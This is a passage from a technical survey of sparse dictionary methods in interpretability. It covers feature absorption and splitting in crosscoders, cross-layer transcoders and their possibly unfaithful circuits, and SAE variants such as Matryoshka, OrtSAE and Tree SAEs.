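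That study mainly aimed to reduce the number of latents that act on the same MLP neuron. In the standard crosscoder, keeping only the latent with the largest contribution to each neuron on each token preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance. Adding a penalty on the contributions of all the other latents raised this to 63%. The 10% doesn't mean that the other latents are copies, since a neuron can respond to several different features. The 63% comes from one layer of one small model, and a stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer.

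The penalty may also encourage splitting. Two latents that write the same direction in different contexts never act on a neuron together, so splitting a feature by context avoids the penalty. The published lists of similar pairs are consistent with this explanation, although the authors don't test it. The 20th most similar pair had a cosine of 0.76 in the standard crosscoder and 0.90 in one trained with a strong penalty. The most similar pair in the strongly penalized crosscoder, with a cosine of 0.999, is a latent for the comma after "Once upon a time" and one for the comma after "One day".

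Absorption lowers a crosscoder's loss for the same reason it lowers an SAE's. In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, absorption cut the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.27. If both features appear at five layers and the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction at each, the average summed penalty falls from 5 × 0.30 = 1.50 to 5 × 0.27 = 1.35.

An acausal crosscoder can spread absorption to layers where the child feature doesn't exist. Suppose "person's name" is present from layer 1, and the model computes which name belongs to the speaker at layer 4. With separate SAEs, the latents for names at layers 1 to 3 would still fire on the speaker's name. A crosscoder latent has a single activation for all layers, so if the speaker latent absorbs the general one, the general latent doesn't fire on the speaker's name at layers 1 to 3 either. A weakly causal latent that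 reads layer 1 avoids this, because it can't respond to something the model only computes at layer 4.

How often crosscoders absorb features is an open question, because neither Lindsey and colleagues nor *fmxcoders* reports absorption rates. The first-letter test by Chanin and colleagues could measure this if it used a separate probe for each layer, since a crosscoder latent writes a different direction at each layer. The test could then show whether the main latents miss the same words at every layer where the model represents the first letter.

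## Do cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits without losing real steps?

Sparse autoencoders describe what the residual stream contains. To trace a circuit, researchers also need to describe what the MLPs compute, so they use transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that read an MLP's input and predict its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace circuits through individual MLPs. When each MLP has its own per-layer transcoder (PLT), latents repeat across layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the strictly causal form of crosscoder, can merge these repeats, but the same ability can let it skip steps that the model really takes.

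### How a CLT replaces the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The latents at layer ℓ read only that layer:

f_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ).

The prediction for each MLP adds up what the latents at that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

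ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ f_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ f_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ.

A PLT has only the last term. In a 20-layer model, a CLT latent has 20 decoder vectors if it is at layer 1 and one if it is at layer 20.

Replacing every y_ℓ with ŷ_ℓ while leaving the attention blocks unchanged gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with a 10-million-latent CLT predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

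A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adds the error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ back at every layer and token. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same steps.

### How the attribution graph is built

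An attribution graph shows how this corrected model reaches its answer. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate next tokens. With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge. If a latent s at layer 2 has activation f_s, and a latent t at layer 5 has encoder e_t, the edge along the residual stream is

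f_s (d_s,2 + d_s,3 + d_s,4) · e_t,

where d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ. With an activation of 3 and dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the edge has a weight of 1.2. Attention heads can carry the same vectors between tokens, which adds further terms. The graph shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer. Removing about 90% of the nodes typically loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

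### From a chain to one node

When later MLPs amplify a feature, a per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a separate latent for each amplification, and the graph shows these latents as a chain. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a PLT path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced it to latents at layer 1, which write directly to the later MLPs.

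| | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Both dictionaries had 10 million latents. Path length is the number of edges between an input token and the answer. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that passes from the input tokens to the answer without going through an error.

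The CLT's shorter paths account for nearly all of its advantage over the PLT in replacement score. If 80% of each node's input in the CLT is free of errors, about 0.8^2.3 ≈ 60% of the influence remains after a path of 2.3 steps. The same rough calculation for the PLT, with 78% and 3.7 steps, gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 40%. A CLT that left out real steps would also score higher because its paths would be shorter, so a high replacement score can't show that the shorter circuit is the right one.

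The advantage of CLTs over PLTs also varies. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that CLTs in GPT-2 generally had better replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar accuracy for the two in an image model.

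### Why do researchers still group latents by hand?

A CLT merges copies across layers but can still split a feature within a layer. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents fire on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such latents into "supernodes" and use these to draw the simplified circuit.

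The researchers tried to automate the grouping of latents by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's connections, but no method covered all the groups they needed. Which latents belong together depends on the prompt, since the three "Digital" latents might play different roles in a sentence about cameras. The researchers put one latent in a group about Michael Jordan because it fired on his name, although it responds more strongly to "synergy".

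Larger CLTs make the problem worse. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents became more specific as the dictionary grew.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares a CLT with a circuit that other researchers had already identified. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", some neurons in GPT-2 small promote years after the first one and suppress earlier years, whatever the first year is. One of the CLT's latents contributes only when the first year ends in a number from 6 to 14, and it mainly promotes endings from 10 to 30. Others promote large numbers regardless of the first year. Goodfire chose the latents from the graph for 1711 alone, which favours latents that suit that year, but the general rule still seems to be spread over many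 latents.

Ablations also suggest that copies remain. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most CLT latents had no effect when ablated individually. On average, only about 185 did in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy, but some of the latents that had no effect may have been irrelevant to the answer.

### A real step disappears

In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

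Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that such losses are systematic. They set the weights of a small network by hand, so its true steps were known. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), n₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

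n₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), n₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, n₁ equals 1. In the opposite case n₂ does, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which reads these results:

y = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ − 1).

It equals 1 only if both XORs are true.

The team trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLT's second-layer latents read n₁ to n₄, as the real neuron does. But with enough sparsity pressure, the CLT never activated a second-layer latent and instead learned a lookup table of eight first-layer latents. Four of them each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and they write the outputs of both layers. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs.

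A single latent can detect one combination of inputs. For example, if a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, then a − b + c − d is 4 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for every other combination, so a latent with a threshold of 3 fires only on that one.

If a researcher sets n₁ to zero between the layers on this input, the real network's answer drops from 1 to 0. But in the CLT's circuit, the answer comes straight from the inputs, so it would stay at 1.

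### Why are extra decoders cheap?

Skipping the second step reduces the number of active latents. In a simplified version of the problem, 12 of the 16 inputs produce some non-zero output, and each can have its own first-layer latent, for an average of 12/16 = 0.75 active latents per input. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs one more latent for y, active on the four inputs where y is true, which raises the average to 1.00. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this extra latent by giving four existing latents a second decoder vector.

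The sparsity penalty charges little for this. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each latent by

λ tanh(c f_i D_i),

where λ and c are constants and D_i is the joint length of the latent's decoder vectors. As in a crosscoder, D_i only doubles with four equally long vectors instead of one, and tanh levels off at 1. If c f_i D_i is 2 with one vector, the penalty is 0.964λ. With four vectors it is 0.999λ. The three extra vectors therefore cost 0.035λ, while a second latent of the original strength would cost another 0.964λ. In a TopK dictionary, which has no such penalty, extra vectors cost nothing.

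Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths for each layer instead of using the joint length. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were spread over the layers. The tanh may explain this. In the example, using the sum would raise c f_i D_i from 4 to 8, but the penalty would stay almost exactly λ.

Lookup tables can become very large, however. A latent that fires on both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must also fire on (1, 1) or (−1, −1), because each pair of inputs sums to (0, 0). Unless other latents correct these errors, the table needs one latent for every combination of inputs that makes the answer true. Two XORs have four such combinations and ten have 1,024, while the real second step needs only one latent.

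This may explain why CLT graphs keep some intermediate steps. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku graph for 36 + 59, latents that combine an ending in 6 with an ending in 9 feed latents for sums ending in 5, which feed one for sums ending in 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the whole final-digit path weakened, while the path for the sum's approximate size stayed mostly intact.

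### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

Lange and colleagues first compared how active latents were distributed across layers. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In PLTs trained the same way, the number was similar across layers.

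Legitimate merging would also produce this pattern. Suppose ten features start at layer 0 and every later MLP amplifies them, while each later layer also computes two new features. PLTs then need 12 active latents at each later layer. A CLT needs ten at layer 0 and only two at each later layer, without losing any steps.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base that could distribute 360 active latents freely over 36 layers. The number of active latents per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, rather than at layer 0, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. Layer 16 is among the hardest layers to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8, far more than expected from how hard it is to reconstruct, which the team attributes to how easily latents can write to later layers. The bias towards early latents therefore also appears in this larger model, but it is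 milder.

A second comparison measured how much latents at each depth contribute to the answer. Across dozens of prompts for Gemma 2 2B, the cumulative contribution rose steadily with depth in PLT graphs. In CLT graphs, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. Different groups trained the two dictionaries, so the difference may not come only from their design. Merged amplification would also, again, attribute more of the contribution to early layers.

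The most specific evidence concerns the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph for this prediction has two important groups of late latents. One promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other fires in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they single out "sell". On this account, the model applies ordinary grammar and adds a memorised correction.

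In the CLT graph, the latents that promote "sell" connect mostly to latents at layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or always fire. The team found no counterpart to the verb-list group, so this graph suggests pure memorisation.

The verb-list latents also respond to verb lists outside the licence. They fired as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is good evidence that the CLT lacks something the model can use, but weaker evidence about how the model normally completes the licence, because a model can respond to a direction that it doesn't depend on. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about the memorisation and the PLT wrong.

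Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for signs of skipping in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how much of each latent's decoder goes to later layers and how closely its encoder matches a single MLP neuron at its own layer. The two measures were negatively correlated in every case, from −0.59 to −0.93. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. But cross-layer superposition predicts the same correlation, because when neurons at several layers build a feature together, its latent should also write to many layers and match no single neuron.

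### Is a missing step a failure?

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that the licence case might show only that this CLT happened to miss a middle-layer latent. The team replied that this was their point, since CLTs miss such latents and the loss favours this. The toy model supports the claim about the loss, but the licence is only one case in a language model, and the team said it was working on more.

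The same reader asked why the skipped step matters in the toy model, given that a one-layer network can compute the function. The team answered that a CLT is meant to reveal how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

Another reader wanted to judge faithfulness by predictions on new inputs, and proposed giving the toy model values other than 1 and −1. For example, on the input (1.8, −1, 0, 0), n₁ is 1.8 and the real network gives y = 0.8. The simplified lookup table gives 0, because the largest sum for any latent is 2.8, below the threshold of 3. A dictionary that had learned the five real neurons would give the correct value of 0.8.

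The team liked the proposal but didn't accept it as a definition. Two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still take different steps. The reader replied that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement narrows once the predictions cover interventions, because two methods that normally give the same answers will usually give different ones when someone changes an intermediate result.

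### How can a researcher recognise a real step?

Lange and colleagues propose testing for cross-layer superposition with an ablation that cuts the connection between two layers. If the later layer's contribution disappears, they take the earlier layer's output to be an intermediate result. As a quicker check, they propose comparing the directions in which the two layers write. If these are nearly perpendicular, the first layer has computed something distinct, and the circuit has two steps.

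In the toy model this is easy, because every value has its own direction. In a language model, an MLP that amplifies "Copenhagen" fails the cutting test, and so does one that computes "Denmark" from it. Comparing directions can distinguish these two cases, but it can't distinguish an MLP that computes "Denmark" from one that relays "Copenhagen" along a new direction, because both fail the cutting test and both have outputs whose directions differ from the original "Copenhagen" direction.

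The inputs that activate the later latent can help distinguish a relayed copy from a Denmark latent. A relayed copy should fire only where "Copenhagen" is present, while a Denmark latent should also respond to Aarhus or the Danish language. Absorption can hide this difference, so the comparison needs a probe as well as the latent's activations.

The standard intervention on CLT latents can miss real steps too. Because one latent writes to several MLPs, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a range of layers, which avoids counting an effect twice. Within that range, the fixed values override what the MLPs would have computed. In the toy model, suppressing a lookup latent over both layers would set y to zero and seem to confirm the shortcut. Altering only the first layer and letting the second recompute its output would reveal the real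 step.

### Per-layer transcoders can mislead too

When the two kinds of graph disagree, the longer one isn't necessarily right. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a single layer that turns each coordinate of its input into its absolute value:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

With varied training data, the transcoder learned these two latents for each coordinate. Olah then set 5% of the training examples to the same vector p, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder added a latent that fires on p and outputs p, and the ordinary latents for those coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on p. This left one active latent for p instead of three. The transcoder had memorised p, even though the layer processes p the same way as any other input.

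The error shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the layer's outputs change with its inputs. In the real layer, changing x₁ affects only y₁. The memorising latent contributes p · ReLU(κ p·x − b), where κ and b are constants, so while it fires, changing x₁ changes y₁, y₂ and y₃ together. The MIT licence is so widely copied that it could produce such a latent in a PLT or a CLT.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to a PLT for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between its Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Latents that closely matched a single neuron reached that figure by themselves, while the rest reached about 0.05. Many of the rest still have clear meanings, but there is little sign that they describe steps in the MLP's computation.

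Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs with the original 18-layer model by making the same change in the model and in each replacement, then tracking its effects. One layer later, the effects in the CLT replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original, and they diverged further with each layer. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their errors in the size of the effects were smaller than the CLTs' after one layer, but in the largest PLTs these errors grew slightly faster over the next few layers.

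## Can training keep a feature in one latent?

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders can merge copies across layers, but a single dictionary can still split or absorb a feature. Preventing this requires changing the training loss or the dictionary's structure. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on SAEs for one layer, so even when a method works, the feature still has a separate latent at the next layer.

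### Tied weights

Absorption depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In the parent-child example, the parent's latent writes p but detects p − c, so it does not activate when the child is present. In an SAE with tied weights, each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, so a latent that writes p responds equally to p and to p + c.

Tying the weights in the four-feature experiment restored one latent per feature. It also worked for ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular, though reconstruction was no longer perfect.

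In the four-feature experiment, the child was present in only a fifth of the parent's cases, and a higher share could change the result. Consider a tied dictionary that mixes the parent p and child c in the directions (p − c)/√2 and (p + c)/√2. It reconstructs p with both latents and p + c with the second alone, and its activations add up to 1.41 either way. With separate latents for p and c, the activations add up to 1 + q on average, where q is the share of the parent's cases that include the child. When q is above about 41%, the sparsity penalty is lower for the mixed dictionary, whose first latent is inactive whenever the child is present. Success in these toy models is therefore weak evidence about language models, where some features nearly always occur together.

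### Small dictionaries inside a large one

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, make absorption costly by requiring the first part of the dictionary to work alone. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents and the loss

loss = ‖a − â_2048‖² + ‖a − â_6144‖² + ‖a − â_14336‖² + ‖a − â_30720‖² + ‖a − â_65536‖²,

where â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A further term keeps latents from going unused.) The first 2,048 latents appear in all five terms, so they tend to learn common, general features.

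Suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest dictionary and the child's is only in the larger ones. On p + c, the small dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it is silent. Absorption silences the parent's latent, so it raises the small dictionary's error, and this outweighs the benefit of fewer activations unless the sparsity penalty is strong. But if both latents are in the same part of the dictionary, every nested dictionary contains both or neither, and the usual incentive for absorption remains.

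Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were compared with standard designs on the first-letter test from SAEBench. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one main latent per letter on average, instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

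In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE has one latent that fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". A standard SAE with 1,000 latents has a separate latent for "Lily", and the latent corresponding to the earlier one no longer fires on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also has a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names still fires on "Lily".

### A narrow dictionary mixes features

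The small inner dictionaries have a separate problem because they mix correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features.

If the dictionary in the parent-child example has only one latent and that latent writes only p, the average squared error is 0.05, because the reconstruction omits the child on the 5% of inputs that contain it. If the latent instead writes p + 0.24c, scaled to length one, and uses the same direction for its encoder, the error falls to 0.038. The added child component reduces the error on p + c by more than it increases the error on p. When the team trained a one-latent SAE with these frequencies, it learned almost this mixture, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's.

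A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because adding c doesn't make the latent fire more often. Tied weights don't help either, because the encoder and decoder contain the same mixture.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which term of the loss favours it | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Which features have a latent | both | only one |
| What changes | the parent's encoder and the child's decoder | the encoder and decoder of the same latent |
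| Effect of a wider dictionary | more absorption | less hedging |
| Required relation | the child occurs (almost) only with the parent | any correlation |

The direction of the correlation also matters. When two features tended not to occur together, the one-latent SAE learned the first feature minus a little of the second. When they tended to occur together without a strict hierarchy, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing.

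To measure hedging in language model SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both this expanded SAE and the original on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, those parts should leave the old decoder directions. The team therefore compared each old latent's decoder direction in the two SAEs, measured how far the difference pointed along the new latents, and subtracted the result for random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, since it leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged.

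On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but hadn't reached zero at 65,536 latents. The innermost Matryoshka dictionary has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Changing the weights of the five loss terms gives a better balance, but both faults remain.

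A latent can therefore have a low absorption score and still mix in other features. For example, a hedged "starts with S" latent could fire on every S-word but also write a little of several correlated features, and those features would affect the text if a researcher steered with the latent.

### Pushing latents apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty on similar decoder directions:

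penalty = γ × the average over latents i of (max_j cos(d_i, d_j))².

The method considers only each latent's nearest neighbour. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another would be slow, so at each step it randomly divides them into eight groups and searches for neighbours within each group.

In the parent-child example, the absorbing latent's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, so absorption adds to the penalty. Sharded latents should add more, since their directions are nearly the same. But the "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B has a cosine of about 0.07 with the general "starts with S" latent. In a group of 8,192 directions, an unrelated one would usually be closer, so the penalty would not count the pair.

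Absorption did fall in practice. These are the results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, all with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70:

| Model and measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: absorption | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Gemma: variance explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Gemma: average cosine with nearest latent | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Llama: absorption | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
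| Llama: variance explained | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
| Llama: average cosine with nearest latent | 0.327 | 0.149 | 0.107 |

OrtSAE removed a little over half of the absorption and left 3–4% more variance unexplained than BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE removed most of the absorption but left about 20% more variance unexplained. OrtSAE's penalty directly targets cosines, so its low cosines are not independent evidence of success. They could be a fault if the model itself uses similar directions for related features.

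The absorption scores are more informative, but they can't be compared with those of Bussmann and colleagues because the two teams used different training text and the scores are for different L0 values. At layer 12 of the same model, Korznikov and colleagues report a reduction of 0.17, or 65%, which implies a BatchTopK score of about 0.26, compared with 0.49 for Bussmann and colleagues.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that OrtSAE acts on the decoder, while the gap caused by absorption is in the encoder. Their penalty also uses activations. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, it adds the L2 norms of their activations over a batch, then multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between their decoder vectors.

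With N inputs in the parent-child example, the roots add up to (√0.25 + √0.05)√N ≈ 0.72√N for separate latents and (√0.20 + √0.10)√N ≈ 0.76√N after full absorption. Unlike the ordinary sparsity penalty, this sum is higher for the absorbing dictionary. The sum alone would still be lower with slight absorption than with none, but the cosine factor makes the penalty zero when the decoders are perpendicular.

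The team proves that the sum rises with absorption when the strengths of the two features meet a certain condition. The condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their own SAEs, and most exceptions were weak cases. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. But the cosine factor would also give the "short" pair almost no weight, even if the two latents were nearest neighbours.

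### Explicit parents and children

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each specific latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does:

child's activation = f_child if f_parent > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A child latent then cannot fully absorb its parent, because silencing the parent would silence the child too. The parent could still fire very weakly, so the loss also trains each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input. However, each latent has only one parent. If the parent of the "short" latent is "starts with S", the gate does not stop the "short" latent from absorbing "adjective".

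The team trained Tree SAEs with about 24,600 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. The Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, and their reconstruction was better than both. Their main drawback is unused latents, because a child latent gets little training when its parent rarely fires. Moving such children to parents that fire more often during training reduces the problem, but the team still lists it as a limitation.

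Two latents can fire together without one being the parent of the other. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The team therefore also requires both latents' decoder directions to align with a linear probe for the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs did.

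Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which the team takes as a sign that they represent different things. But ruling out sharding would also require comparing the children's decoder directions.

### A group of directions as the unit

Some splitting may happen because a feature needs more than one direction. The months of the year, for example, form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. If only one latent could fire at a time, an SAE would need 32 directions to reconstruct every point on a circle to within 10% of its radius. Two perpendicular directions can reconstruct the whole circle, but the sparsity penalty still favours adding more. On a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between the two directions needs activations that add up to 1.41, while a third latent pointing directly at it needs an activation of only 1.

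Dalili and Mahdavi therefore replace single latents with groups of six directions. The SAE keeps the groups that respond most strongly and sets the rest to zero. Within an active group, all six coordinates can vary without a sparsity penalty. A separate term, based on the singular values of each group's encoder and decoder combined, discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need.

One experiment used 4,096 groups trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 20 groups active per token. The baselines were standard SAEs with the same number of decoder directions and an L0 of 120.

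| Measure | Groups | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member (such as which weekday) | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Score for automatic labels | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept-family test counts a whole group as one unit but each standard latent separately, which may favour the groups. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores individual coordinates in both kinds of SAE. Next-token prediction worsens by 1.3% with the grouped SAE, about four times the 0.3% lost with the best standard SAE.

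Groups also reduce duplication but don't eliminate it. The team found 77 latents that respond to month names in a public SAE for Mistral-7B, and eight groups that do so in their own SAE. Removing the part of the activation in the main month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%, so the rest of the activation still supported the answer in many cases.

A group can combine features that a reader would want to separate. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Labeling it "time" in a circuit would hide which of these mattered, and the researcher would have to examine the group's six coordinates to find out.

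### Is there one correct set of latents?

These methods all assume that some arrangements of latents are better than others, and most of their scores depend on features that researchers chose in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether SAEs can find a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of latents that can't be divided further.

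The first experiment, called stitching, tests completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. It uses eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the combined SAE writes the same information twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead.

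Latents with a decoder cosine below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's squared error was higher than the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where this latent fired and by 0.48 elsewhere, so the smaller SAE seems to miss something on those inputs.

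The second experiment tests whether latents can be divided. The team trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE, rebuilding each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The last part resembles absorption, since the direction for one name also includes a spelling feature. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time.

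The meta-latents resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size, so a larger dictionary contains some new features and some combinations of features that a smaller one represents separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is correct and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decomposition of the latents is incomplete. The experiment also doesn't show that the model combines these parts. Later layers could read an "Einstein" direction as a single unit, even if a sum of other directions approximates it.

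Paulo and Belrose's comparison of seeds showed that randomness in training also makes it harder to find a unique set of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee such a set, because the same features may not recur across runs or sparsity levels.

There is also evidence for a stable core of features. Most features in Peng and colleagues' 4,000-latent dictionaries recurred at every larger size, and *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, which tests the same idea, finds shared features in SAEs trained on different data. Both views could be partly right. Some features may recur in nearly every dictionary, while the rest depend on the dictionary's size, sparsity and seed.

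Without a canonical set of units, a latent can only be called a duplicate with respect to a particular feature. Separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" are duplicates for detecting whether a word starts with L, but not for detecting capitalisation. A latent labelled "starts with S" that doesn't fire on "short" is wrong on any choice of units, because a reader who trusts the label will expect it to fire. The latent that does fire on "short" duplicates only the spelling information, so deleting it as redundant would also remove the other information it adds about the word.
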